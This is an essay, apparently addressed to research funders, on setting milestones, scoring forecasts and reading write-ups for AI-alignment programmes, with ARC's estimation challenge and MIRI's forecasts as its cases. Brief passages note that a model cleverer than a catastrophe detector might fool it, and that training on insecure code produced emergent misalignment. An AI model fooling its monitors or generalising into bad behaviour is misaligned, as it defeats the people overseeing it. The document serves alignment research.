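The first special case was the geometry problem of finding what fraction of all directions in a high-dimensional space lies within 90 degrees of every direction in a random set. This fraction is also the chance that a simple one-layer network outputs only zeros. ARC's algorithm adds the random directions one at a time. After each addition, it replaces the exact description of the region that meets the condition, which would soon become unmanageable, with the best approximation by a simple polynomial. At the end, it computes the polynomial's average exactly. ARC extended the method to other problems, such as estimating how often a random logical formula is true.

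ARC next studied random multilayer perceptrons, which are plain layered neural networks with random weights instead of trained ones. Its method, cumulant propagation, starts from the known statistics of the inputs, such as means, variances and correlations, and approximates how they change after each layer. By the 2025 post, ARC had a sketch of a proof and tests in which the method was competitive with sampling. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, its 2026 paper on these networks gives methods that beat sampling when the layers are wide but break down as the number of layers grows.

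Trained networks have been harder. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained, but it had not solved the problem.

The 2026 account places these results within a much longer plan. ARC would watch a model train, detect structure as it forms, turn that structure into an explanation, estimate the probability of catastrophe, and then train the model to reduce it. The estimators are the most advanced part. The next part is finding structure and using it. The author writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". ARC has spent very little time on real-world inputs, which do not follow a neat mathematical distribution. It has also spent little time recently on deciding what behaviour to reward, which the author considers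 the most neglected part of the agenda.

A funder could use this account to set better milestones than ARC's list of solved cases suggests. Estimators for new types of random network are easy to hand out to academics, and the author says that each one still teaches ARC something important, but that may not stay true for long. The 2025 post singles out random recurrent networks, which reuse the same weights at every step and so can develop structure that other random networks almost never have. Its author thought that solving this case might be major progress towards the whole principle. A full understanding of a simple trained network would be an even more useful milestone for a funder, because ARC's plan is weakest at dealing with structure.

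### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition company AIcrowd launched a public contest to improve ARC's estimates for random networks, with a warm-up round that opened on 28 May. According to AIcrowd, entrants submit a program that receives the weights of a network it has not seen before and estimates the average value of each number in the final layer, within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Lower error improves the score, and using fewer operations earns a bonus. AIcrowd determines the final ranking by running each team's chosen entry on new networks generated from a secret seed.

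Entrants could use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote beforehand that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling altogether. The contest was therefore a test of that expectation as well as a search for a better method.

In Phase 1, which had networks 256 numbers wide and 32 layers deep, sampling did better. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* says that the best-performing methods tended to be variations of it. *A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), a participant's unofficial survey written with the help of a language model, reports that one team's new mechanistic estimator had 77% less error than an earlier cumulant method on a set of 30 networks. On the same networks, its error was still 7.94 times that of a quasi-Monte Carlo method, a relative of sampling that spreads test inputs out evenly instead of choosing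 them at random.

Another team had expected the opposite. In its Phase 1 write-up, *Variance reduction beats closure refinement*, the team admits that it spent most of its effort on an analytic method and recorded in its notes that this method was beating sampling. Its improved sampling method turned out to be better. A sheltered team with only its own notes to go by might have kept its mistaken belief for years.

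These results do not refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible algorithms, not what entrants could build in six weeks. ARC had also said before the contest that its methods broke down in deep networks. But AIcrowd then made the Phase 2 networks four times wider and half as deep, saying it wanted to make cumulant methods more competitive. Organisers may reasonably do this to encourage better cumulant methods, but it makes Phase 2 an easier test of ARC's approach, and a win there for mechanistic methods would not change the result on deeper networks. A funder should record the two results separately, with the reason for the change. AIcrowd set Phase 2 to close on 17 October 2026.

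### Whether matching sampling is an easier substitute for alignment

ARC argues that the new standard is better than having none for three reasons. The standard has some philosophical justification, because mechanistic estimates ought to be able to compete with sampling. A proof or an experiment can show whether a method meets it. Estimating a network's outputs would also directly help in estimating the chance of a catastrophe. The first reason is still a belief, but the other two are advantages over a goal such as "explain neural networks".

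The most obvious objection to studying random networks is that they have not learned anything. People worry about AI systems because training might produce one that deceives them, and a network with random weights has no such tendency. ARC is betting that it can start with random networks and then adapt its methods to each step of training. That bet may be sensible, but a team could solve every random case and still have no idea how to extend its methods to trained networks.

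Rare events, which matter most here, pose a subtler problem. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe with probability *p* = 10⁻¹⁸, and an estimator always returns zero. Its squared error is *p*², while sampling with *N* inputs has an expected squared error of about *p*/*N*. The zero estimator is therefore at least as accurate as sampling for any *N* up to about 1/*p*, or 10¹⁸ samples. This is because sampling would almost certainly find no catastrophes and return zero too.

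The full principle rules this trick out, because the same estimator must also work on networks that fail often, and at every ε. A milestone that covered only well-behaved networks would not exclude it. A funder who cares about rare failures could set a harder test, which an estimator that always returned zero would fail. Someone would secretly build failure rates between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹⁸ into twenty networks, and the estimator would have to rank the networks by failure rate.

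The undefined word "mechanistic" is another weak point. Without the third condition, ordinary sampling would satisfy the principle, so whether the principle is satisfied depends on the judgement of ARC's own researchers. They tried to replace this judgement with a formal test. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes their conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does slightly better than sampling, by enough to keep its total error over all values of *N* finite. The total for sampling is infinite, because its error falls in proportion to 1/*N* and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the conjecture held, researchers or AI systems might have found mechanistic estimators by searching for ones with a finite total, without having to define "mechanistic".

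The team worked on this for about six months and was about to release a paper when an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample. The researchers checked it with Lean, a program that verifies proofs. The test had also proved unfaithful in another way, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often pass it but are not mechanistic. A team that treated the finite total as its goal could have passed by improving on sampling, as the best entrants in Phase 1 did.

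Hilton and colleagues see the counterexample as only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle. That is plausible, because the principle requires less. But the counterexample leaves the principle dependent on an informal word and makes it less likely that any simple formal test can replace that word.

Even a complete proof of the principle would leave much of the alignment problem unsolved. An estimate of how often the detector will report a catastrophe is only useful if the detector is right, and a model cleverer than the detector might fool it. ARC hopes to deal with this through mechanistic anomaly detection, a way to notice when an output looks good for an unusual reason. The 2026 account says its author cannot begin to explain how that would work and suspects that nobody else at ARC can either. Matching sampling is therefore a fair milestone for the estimators, but they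 are only one part of ARC's plan, so success with random networks should raise a funder's confidence in the whole plan only a little.

### Trying to pass without making progress

A funder can ask of any milestone whether a team could pass it without making progress on the real problem, and who has tried to find a way. The second question matters because people who write a milestone usually imagine a team passing it honestly. ARC's researchers found the loophole in their first definition because they looked for one.

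The contest shows how quickly people find shortcuts when there is money to win. ARC had warned that entrants could hack the program that counted their arithmetic, and in Phase 2 AIcrowd banned all computation that the program could not count. In a forum thread, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, a participant noticed that one entry used the same amount of computing on every private network but varying amounts on the public ones, which suggested that it might have been tuned to the public set. jamesrahenry reports that two entries at the top of the public leaderboard, with lower errors than any published technique could explain, disappeared after a final rescoring. Nobody has publicly established how they got their scores.

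Entrants can also take legitimate shortcuts. AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* confirms that they may train an estimator beforehand on large amounts of sampled data, because the organisers cannot track that computing. An entrant could score well this way and teach the Alignment Research Center (ARC) very little about how to explain a network, so ARC added a prize that does not depend on score alone. ARC's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* reserve $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2 for the method that most improves ARC's understanding, and say ARC is less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants and code that nobody can interpret. However, ARC is judging progress on its own theory, so a funder who copies this arrangement should give the decision to someone outside the programme.

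The funder of a sheltered programme has to pay someone to look for loopholes in its milestones, because the programme does not have hundreds of competitors looking for them. One person who did not write the milestone, with two weeks and a good AI system, could try the obvious tricks, such as returning a constant, memorising the answers, using the best existing method, or solving an easier problem that fits the same wording. The lead then rewrites the milestone and keeps a record of what that person tried.

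Having an attacker look for shortcuts can make a milestone much more informative. Suppose the funder puts the odds that a programme is on course at one to four. A programme that is on course would pass the milestone 80% of the time, and a failing one would pass 60% of the time by using a shortcut. A pass then improves the odds only to one to three. If the attacker finds the shortcut and the lead closes it, so that a failing programme would pass only 10% of the time, a pass improves the odds to two to one.

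### Expiry dates and time without milestones

ARC spent about a person-year on the conjecture that the OpenAI model disproved. Hilton and colleagues call this a strategic mistake, even given what they could have known at the start. Their main reason is that they should have expected AI systems to have a good chance of solving such a formal problem soon. ARC has since moved effort towards conceptual work, writing and infrastructure.

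Before adopting a formal milestone, a lead should ask whether an AI system might settle the problem within a year. If so, the team can write the problem down carefully, give it to each new system and work on something else in the meantime. The team should also try to disprove a conjecture before building on it. In a four-person programme that costs £1 million a year, a person-year costs £250,000 and a person-month about £21,000. If a month spent trying to disprove the conjecture has a 30% chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise have wasted a person-year, it saves £75,000 on average.

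Every milestone should also have an expiry date, perhaps twelve months after the team adopts it. It then lapses unless the lead can explain, in a page or less, why the answer still matters. Without an expiry date, a team may keep working on a question because it is on the list, even after the reason for asking it has gone. When a milestone lapses or changes, the funder should keep the old wording, as with the original problem statement.

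Some of the team's time should have no milestone at all. A quarter of the team's time is a reasonable starting point, though no study supports that exact figure. Otherwise, the team will neglect questions that nobody can yet state precisely in favour of those with a test and a deadline. This may be why ARC is currently working steadily on estimators but doing very little on what behaviour to reward. The 2026 account offers another explanation, that few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on what to reward. Both explanations may be true, and protected time would help with either. The funder should ask only for a short note on how the team spent this time, because a demand for results would turn it into another milestone.

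A team with two or three active milestones can still think seriously about each one. As with the smaller meetings, missing a milestone should not affect the team's funding before the first full review.

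## Forecasting progress and scoring the forecasts

A missed milestone is bad news if the research lead was sure the team would reach it, but unsurprising if the lead gave it a 20% chance. The funder can tell these cases apart only if the lead wrote down the expectation beforehand. So at the start of each period, the lead records how much progress they expect from each line of work. At the end, someone grades the actual progress on the same scale and calculates how far off the forecasts were.

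A good score suggests that the lead understands the work and can tell problems that are nearly solved from ones that will take years. This is useful to the funder, who relies on the lead's judgement for much else. But the score doesn't show whether the work matters. A lead can correctly forecast modest progress on a question that has no bearing on AI safety, and the lead of a stuck programme can get a perfect score by forecasting no progress. An unexpected breakthrough will also lower the score, even though that year may be the programme's best.

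### MIRI's forecasts for 2015 to 2017

Soares, who then led MIRI, predicted how much progress it would make in five research areas. On his scale, 1 meant "limited" progress, 3 "modest" and 5 "sizable". He and Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, graded the progress.

Logical uncertainty is the problem of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has proved yet. MIRI graded it together with naturalized induction, which is about how a system can learn about a world it is part of. Decision theory is about how a system should work out the consequences of its possible choices. Vingean reflection is about how a system can trust the reasoning of a more capable successor. Error tolerance covers keeping a system correctable when its designers have made mistakes, and value specification covers giving it the right goals.

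The figures come from MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018). Each cell gives the forecast and then the grade.

| Area | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | Total miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 3 → 5 | 5 → 5 | 2 → 2 | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 3 → 3 | 0 |
| Vingean reflection | 3 → 3 | 1 → 4 | 1 → 4 | 6 |
| Error tolerance | 3 → 1 | 3 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 5 |
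| Value specification | 1 → 1 | 3 → 2 | 1 → 1 | 1 |

The misses add up to 14 points over 15 cells, an average of about 0.93, which is nearly a full step on a five-step scale. Two areas account for 11 of the 14 points.

MIRI had expected little progress on Vingean reflection in 2016 because it had seen no major advance there since late 2012 and planned to work on it less. According to MIRI's review of the year, logical induction, which Garrabrant had developed for a different area, then solved several problems in Vingean reflection. Progress on error tolerance was slower than expected, partly because the work was at an early stage and partly because the team spent much of its time in mid-to-late 2016 writing up results. The lead had misjudged the mathematics in the first area and, to some extent, the time available for research in the second. If a lead records the planned person-months beside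 each forecast, a funder can tell these two kinds of error apart.

In 2018 Garrabrant took over the forecasting and sorted the research into new categories. Most of Vingean reflection, error tolerance and value specification went into a category called robust delegation. MIRI translated the old figures into the new categories, giving nine cells for 2015 to 2017. The forecasts in those cells missed by a total of 6 points, an average of about 0.67 per cell.

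The forecasts had not improved. In 2016 Vingean reflection came in three points above its forecast, error tolerance two below and value specification one below, for a total miss of six. With the three areas merged into robust delegation, the forecast for the same year is 3 and the grade is 4, a miss of one. The merged figures match the highest forecast and the highest grade among the three old areas. This fits a scale that counts only the largest result, but it means that a forecast about one problem can be scored against a result on another. MIRI warned that the misses had been in opposite directions and that the regrouping made its 2016 predictions look more accurate than they were.

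Averaging the points is also questionable. According to MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), three "limited" results do not equal one "modest" result, and ten modest results in a year still count only as "modest". Each forecast also combined the chance of a result and its likely size in one number. Suppose a lead thinks a line of work is equally likely to earn a 1 or a 5. Any forecast from 1 to 5 then has an expected error of two points, so the lead gets no credit for knowing that the outcome will be extreme.

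### Comparing the forecasts with last year's grades

An average miss of 0.93 means little until the funder knows how well someone could do without any insight into the research. One naive rule predicts that every area will get the same grade as the year before. The 2015 grades make it possible to test this rule on 2016 and 2017.

| Area | Misses by MIRI's forecasts, 2016 and 2017 | Misses by "same as last year", 2016 and 2017 |
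|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty and naturalized induction | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| Decision theory | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Vingean reflection | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Error tolerance | 2, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Value specification | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Total | 10 | 7 |

Over these ten cells, the naive rule misses by 0.7 points on average and MIRI's forecasts miss by 1.0.

The rule's better score does not show that Soares understood the research poorly. The rule was closer in three cells, Soares was closer in two, and they tied in the other five. Without the 2017 cell for Vingean reflection, both would have missed by seven points over nine cells. The cells are also not independent, since logical induction affected more than one area. Soares made the boldest correct forecast, that progress on logical uncertainty would fall from "sizable" to "weak-to-modest" in 2017. That outcome was partly in his control, though, because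 his forecasts took account of how many hours researchers would spend on each area.

The data also have problems. Soares's expectations for 2015 are known only from a summary he jotted down in 2016, which MIRI first reported in *2015 in review* (2016). He made the 2016 forecasts early in the year, but MIRI (2016) published them only in August. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) gives the 2016 forecast for logical uncertainty, by then part of a category called embedded world-models, as 3, while MIRI's other pages give it as 5. This looks like a copying error, but using 3 would raise the total miss over the 15 cells from 14 points to 16.

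Most importantly, the researchers graded their own work. They gave logical uncertainty a 5 in both 2015 and 2016, while Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's best papers from those years, saw "relatively limited progress" on the wider research agenda. Ten self-assigned grades on a rough scale provide no evidence that MIRI's forecasts added any information beyond the previous year's grades, but they also can't show that MIRI forecast badly.

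Forecasts in other fields can also look better than they are when nobody compares them with a simple rule. In one test reported in *Predictive Credit* (2026), a study of forecasts of experimental results, forecasters got the direction of the effect right in 65 of 111 cases. Someone who always predicted an improvement would have been right in 64 of them.

### The 2018 results and the end of the public forecasts

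Garrabrant forecast progress for February to December 2018 and graded the results himself. He gave decision theory a 2 after forecasting a 3, embedded world-models a 1 after forecasting a 3, and robust delegation a 1 after forecasting a 2. Subsystem alignment, which is about keeping a system's parts from working against each other, and "other" both received the 2 he had forecast. His forecasts missed by 0.8 points on average and were never too low. Three of the categories also had grades for 2017, and using those grades as the 2018 forecasts would have missed by five points in total, compared with four for Garrabrant.

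However, he graded only published work. MIRI had kept a larger share of its research private under its nondisclosure policy than he expected when he made the forecasts, and it told readers not to treat the grades as a guide to its overall progress. A 1 might mean that the research had gone badly or that the best result was secret. The date assigned to a result could also change a grade. Garrabrant rated one result on embedded world-models a 2 but counted it towards 2017, because MIRI's researchers had produced it that year, although they wrote it up in 2018. Had he counted it towards 2018, the forecast for that category would have been off by one point instead of two.

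In a May 2019 review, MIRI decided not to register new predictions because it did not know what it would disclose that year. It described its progress on the new, mostly private research as "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", though slower than it would have liked. By the end of 2020, MIRI had concluded that this research had largely failed.

MIRI had a good reason to stop making public forecasts about public results, since it was uncertain what it would disclose. But that uncertainty is a problem only when forecasts are graded on disclosed results. MIRI could have forecast all of its research in private, and may have done so. It could then have released the numbers without describing any results. Forecasts that stayed high until the end would have shown donors that the leaders had not seen the failure coming, while a steady fall from 2019 would have shown that they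 had noticed the trouble early.

### How well researchers forecast results

The closest evidence on people forecasting their own research comes from medicine. In *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022) asked investigators who had just registered a trial for the probability that it would succeed on its main outcome, recruit all its patients and finish on time. They scored the answers with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

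| Event | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the main outcome | 60% | 43% | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 79% | 43% | 0.38 |
| Finishing on time | 72% | 13% | 0.52 |

The investigators were too optimistic about every outcome, and their forecasts of recruitment and timing were less accurate than always saying 50% would have been. Their forecasts of the main outcome were still informative. In pairs of trials where one succeeded and the other didn't, the investigator on the successful trial had given the higher probability about three quarters of the time. For finishing on time, the figure was 55%, which is close to guessing. A funder might therefore give more weight to a lead's view of which idea will work than to the lead's view of when. But only 17% of the investigators replied, and each forecast a single trial, so the study cannot show how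 accurate any one of them would be over several years.

People are no better at forecasting the results of AI research when the ideas are someone else's. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) showed experts in language technology descriptions of two competing methods and asked which had scored higher on a set of benchmarks. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs, and their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as guessing. Choosing the best expert on each topic after the fact raised this to 60%. A language model trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to look up papers reached 64.4%, which on 45 pairs is only seven more correct answers than the majority vote. The experts spent about nine minutes on each pair, whereas a research lead spends years with the ideas, so their result probably understates what a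 lead can do.

A forecaster's confidence may show which of their own predictions are more reliable, but not whether they are more accurate than a less confident colleague. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked experts to predict the results of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The experts were right about 20% of the time, but their accuracy rose from about 5% on the results they considered least predictable to about 80% on those they considered most predictable. DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, found that people who were more confident in their forecasts tended to be less accurate, and that expertise in the field did not help. A funder should therefore take into account that a lead is more confident about one line of work than another, but should not favour a lead for being more confident than other leads.

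DellaVigna and Vivalt also found that forecasters overestimated effects on average, although the average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports the same overoptimism among behavioural scientists, whose forecasts were often worse than those of simple rules.

Researchers seem to be better at ranking their own work than at putting numbers on it. For *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025), Su, Collina and colleagues had authors rank their own 2023 submissions to ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Over the next 16 months, the papers that authors ranked highest received twice as many citations as those they ranked lowest, and the rankings predicted citations better than the reviewers' scores did. Ranking prevents authors from claiming that all their papers are excellent. But these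 authors ranked finished papers, and citations are one of the proxies that a sheltered programme is meant to avoid.

### A private forecasting record

A sheltered programme can keep a better record than MIRI's without publishing anything. The hypothetical programme from the earlier sections, with four researchers and a first full review at month 36, could make forecasts every six months.

The lead and the funder should fix the lines of work at the start and keep them until the review. If the lead later wants different categories, the record can show both versions side by side. They should also include a line called "other", because important results are often unexpected. Researchers discovered in 2025 that training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. *Finding emergent misalignment*, an account by one of them, explains that the experiment had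 been in a backlog of failed ones while the team worked on something else. Without an "other" line, that team's forecasts would have had no place for its most important result.

The lead gives two probabilities for each line, rather than a point on a scale. The first is the probability that the team will at least narrow the question, for instance by solving a special case or ruling out a family of methods. The second is the probability that it will settle the question. A record for one half-year might look like this.

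| Line of work | Planned person-months | Chance of narrowing or settling | Chance of settling | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A method for one-layer networks | 10 | 70% | 20% | Narrowed |
| A precise definition of "deceive" | 4 | 50% | 10% | Neither |
| Whether the internal signals survive more training | 4 | 60% | 30% | Settled |
| Other | 6 | 30% | 5% | Neither |

On the first line, the lead's Brier scores are (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04, which average 0.065. The average over all four lines is about 0.14. Someone who knew nothing about the work and gave every line a 50% chance of at least narrowing and a 10% chance of settling would have scored 0.23.

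The Brier score rewards honesty. If the lead really believes that the chance of an event is *q* but writes down *p*, the expected score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²,

which is lowest when *p* equals *q*. The score also rewards a lead for telling promising lines from hopeless ones. Checking only whether events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time would not do this. As *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?* (2026) points out, someone who says 30% about every study is perfectly calibrated if 30% of them replicate, but has given no hint about which ones will.

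The lead should seal the forecasts on the day they are made. A sealed copy would have shown whether MIRI's 2016 forecast was a 3 or a 5. The lead can leave the forecasts with a third party or send the funder a cryptographic hash, a short string that is computed from the file and changes if anyone alters a single character. Before computing the hash, the lead should add random text to the file so that nobody can find the numbers by trying every likely combination. If even the names of the lines are sensitive, the funder can see them as A, B and C.

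Someone other than the lead should grade the work, and should finish before opening the forecasts so that they don't influence the grades. The outside reader who has full access to the work but no vote on renewal is a natural choice. This person grades everything the team has done, published or not, and dates each result by when the team obtained it. A second person can grade a few lines separately to check that the grades don't depend too much on one reader's taste.

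The lead's forecasts should be compared with at least two baselines. One is the previous period's grades, repeated, and the other is the reader's probabilities, based on the team's latest notes and sealed at the same time as the lead's. If the reader forecasts just as well, the lead's inside knowledge isn't adding much. If the lead does much better, the funder has a reason to give weight to the lead's account when the lead and the reader disagree.

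Even a careful record takes years to become informative. Forecasting every half-year for three years whether the team will at least narrow a question in each of four lines of research gives 24 forecasts. A lead with an 80% chance of getting each forecast right has a 96% chance of getting at least 16 right, compared with 8% for someone tossing a coin. With ten forecasts, the number of cells in the MIRI comparison, the lead has an 88% chance of getting at least seven right, compared with 17% for the coin-tosser. Both calculations assume that the outcomes are independent, so a breakthrough that helps several lines at once makes the record less informative than it looks.

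The score should never directly affect the programme's funding. If it did, the lead would choose dull problems with predictable answers, as they would under a paper quota, because honest forecasts about risky work are often close to 50% and score poorly. If the funder treats the probabilities as promises, the lead will give low ones. The people who vote on renewal should therefore not see any forecasts until month 36, when they can use the whole record to decide how far to trust the lead's judgement.

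Keeping the record might take the lead an hour and the reader a day or two every six months. There is little reason to expect it to improve the research. Smith (2026), in *The Little Scientist*, built an AI research agent that had to state a hypothesis and a numerical prediction before each experiment, then removed parts of this routine to see which ones helped. The full routine did worse than repeatedly asking the same model for a fresh solution, and cost seven to eight times as much to run. This result, from one agent on one kind of problem, is weak evidence about human researchers, but it is a reason to keep the forms short.

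## Using internal write-ups as evidence

The outside reader who grades the lead's forecasts needs to know what the team now understands, and an intermediate write-up provides this before there is a finished result. Researchers have reasons to resent writing these, and Nate Soares gave several when MIRI announced its nondisclosed-by-default policy in 2018. He was arguing against writing for outsiders, but a research lead could use some of the same arguments to refuse to write a private document for the funder.

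### Soares's case against writing things up

The simplest reason for not publishing was time. MIRI believed it was in a hurry, and its researchers could not develop half-finished ideas and explain them to strangers at the same time. The paper on logical induction ran to 130 pages, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *Stuff That's Happened*. But the time was not entirely lost, since Soares wrote that the authors became less confused by writing that paper.

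Soares also thought that people think less freely when they imagine an audience. MIRI's researchers worried about speeding up dangerous AI, so they shied away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet worked out. They reported thinking more freely in closed rooms and at retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared without a deliberate decision. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from people inside MIRI, and nobody seems to have compared the ideas produced in open and closed settings.

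Soares's third argument was that early ideas help few readers. Michael Faraday recorded his intuitions about electromagnetism in hundreds of pages of notes and diagrams, which James Clerk Maxwell later condensed into a few equations. Most scientists could safely wait for the equations. Soares had also met many people who had read MIRI's papers and badly misunderstood the reasons for the research. But the comparison supports keeping good notes, because Maxwell worked out his equations by reading Faraday.

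The last argument was that publishing can be dangerous, which Soares explained with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic tracks an upper and a lower bound for every number in a calculation, so the user knows how large the error could be. It doesn't make computers faster, and an alignment insight of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory cannot by itself recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to discovering systems that can. Nobody can easily tell in advance which of the two a new insight will resemble. Soares conceded that this matters less if powerful AI is close, because new ideas would then have little time to influence how people build it. That concession matters more now than it did in 2018, given the rapid progress that upset ARIA's plans.

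### What still counts against a private document

Two of these arguments are much weaker when the only reader is one trusted outsider. This reader most needs to see the half-formed ideas. A private document can leak, but the risk is much smaller than with publication, and the team can leave out a dangerous detail and explain it in person.

The argument about audience is harder to dismiss. Researchers may tidy up their thoughts for any reader, even one who has no vote on renewal and so is more like a colleague in a private discussion than a journal referee. They should therefore be free to keep rough notes that nobody outside the team sees without their consent.

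Write-ups take time away from research. If the four researchers in the invented programme together spend ten working days on write-ups every half-year, that is 20 of their roughly 880 working days a year, or about 2%. In a programme that costs £1 million a year, this comes to about £23,000. Polishing the prose for a funder's board could easily double or triple that figure, so the terms should explicitly allow rough prose.

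MIRI's policy is compatible with all of this. Before 2018, its researchers worried about whether an idea was dangerous before sharing it even with each other. The policy let them develop ideas first and decide about secrecy only when someone wanted to release one. A team can treat its write-ups the same way.

### A template for becoming less confused

Soares had complained that no venue would announce this kind of progress, and he also apologised that his academic papers explained poorly what had confused him. A sheltered programme can ask its team for a document, written to a five-part template, explaining what used to confuse them and what they can now say.

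| Part | What the team writes |
|---|---|
| The earlier confusion | A question the team could not answer, with an example of the nonsense that resulted |
| What it can now state | The new claim, with a worked example |
| What this rules out | Methods or hopes that nobody needs to pursue any longer |
| What would refute it | A finding that would make the team withdraw the claim |
| Failed approaches | Each serious attempt, and the step at which it broke down |

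The first part protects the team against a reader who finds the new claim obvious. A team that has had a bad year can still show serious work in the last part, even if it has nothing to put in the second.

### The template filled in for logical induction

Logical induction is a good test of the template because it is MIRI's own example of deconfusion. The material below comes mostly from *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016).

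The earlier confusion was that nobody could say how to be sensibly unsure about mathematics. Someone who hasn't worked out the 87,653rd digit of π might give a 10% chance that it is a 7. But probability theory requires that if *A* implies *B*, then *B* is at least as likely as *A*. If the digit is a 7, then in logic every statement implies that it is, including 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure about the digit as about 1 + 1 = 2. Standard probability theory therefore cannot describe someone who hasn't finished the calculation. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised the problem by 1950, and Aaronson noted that readers of his blog had raised it repeatedly, so the confusion extended beyond MIRI.

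The team can now define a logical inductor. In the definition, each mathematical statement is a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. Each day, a reasoner sets a price for every share, which is the probability it assigns to the statement. Meanwhile, a slow process proves theorems one by one. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount.

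Suppose the reasoner keeps pricing shares in "this digit of π is a 7" at 30 cents for successive digits. A trader who sells these shares collects 30 cents each time and pays out $1 about one time in ten, for an average profit of 20 cents. The trader makes about $2,000 over 10,000 digits, and the profit keeps growing with more digits. A logical inductor's price must therefore settle near 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

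Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computer program can set such prices. Any single trader has some set of prices at which it does not trade. Each day, the program combines a growing number of traders into one large trader, then finds prices at which that large trader does not trade.

A logical inductor cannot always approach certainty about a true general statement as it sees more and more examples of it, though this would be a desirable property. Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that no computable method can always do this if it also avoids unjustified certainty and meets even a weak standard of consistency. An honest write-up would credit this result to them, and a reader grading MIRI's progress in 2016 should not count it.

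An error in the proofs would refute the theorem. The broader claim is that the market test captures part of what good reasoning about mathematics is. In its favour, the authors collected 17 properties that earlier writers had wanted, designed their method to have two of them, and proved that ten more followed. A reasoner who passed the test and still reasoned badly would be evidence against it. Such a reasoner is easy to construct. The test forbids only unlimited profits, so a reasoner could set absurd prices for its first million days and still pass. The authors acknowledge that their guarantees apply only in the long run and that the algorithm is impractical.

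**Failed approaches.** The philosopher Bruno de Finetti had required that no bookmaker be able to guarantee a profit from a reasoner's bets. This demands too much, because a bookmaker can guarantee one by knowing a single mathematical fact that the reasoner doesn't. MIRI repaired the idea by limiting how much computation the bookmaker can use. Marcus Hutter and colleagues had defined probabilities with many good properties, but no computer can even approximate them. Others had required *B* to be at least as probable as *A* only once someone proves that *A* implies *B*, which leaves open what the probabilities should be before then.

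Garrabrant's *History of the Development of Logical Induction* starts in June 2013, three years before the logical induction paper, and mostly describes other people's failed attempts. It also includes an early proposal of his own, which was to repeatedly look for groups of statements whose probabilities should add up to one but didn't. A funder who visited in 2015 would have found little except such attempts. Dated notes on why each one failed would have been the best available evidence that the work was making progress.

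Even a well-completed template doesn't show that a result makes AI safer. Soares called logical induction an interesting hint about how AI systems might reason, not a full answer, and wrote that machine-learning researchers had no practical use for it. The funder still has to check the result against the chain of steps in the original terms.

### How to read a series of write-ups

A reader can judge whether a team is learning by comparing two versions of its write-up, since a single version shows only how well the team can explain itself. The reader should mark each question in the older version as closed, narrowed, renamed or dropped. Renaming is the hardest to spot. For example, a team might ask in one version why its method fails on networks with two layers, and in the next how the method depends on "coupling between layers". The reader can ask for one case that the team can work out with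 the new wording but couldn't with the old, and mark the question as renamed if there isn't one.

A write-up should explain in a sentence why each dropped question was dropped, since a team may drop a question because it was misguided or because it was difficult. The reader should also look for claims that get weaker from one version to the next without explanation.

A stronger test is to give the write-up to someone from another team and ask them to use it. Soares pointed out that people can pass deconfusion on to others, as mathematicians did with infinity. The funder could pay this person to spend a week trying to solve two problems using only the write-up. The authors would already have solved the first but left its solution out of the write-up, and the second would be unsolved.

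Logical induction passes this test. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) restates the theory, calls it the crown jewel of research on the subject, and builds on it. It also explains a point that a careless reader would miss. If shares paid out only when someone proved a statement, then shares in a statement that can't be proved or disproved would be worth nothing, as would shares in its negation, and the two probabilities would add up to zero instead of one. The theory instead values a trader's shares in every world consistent with what the theorem-prover has shown so far. In each of those worlds, either the statement or its negation is true, so one share of each is worth $1 in total.

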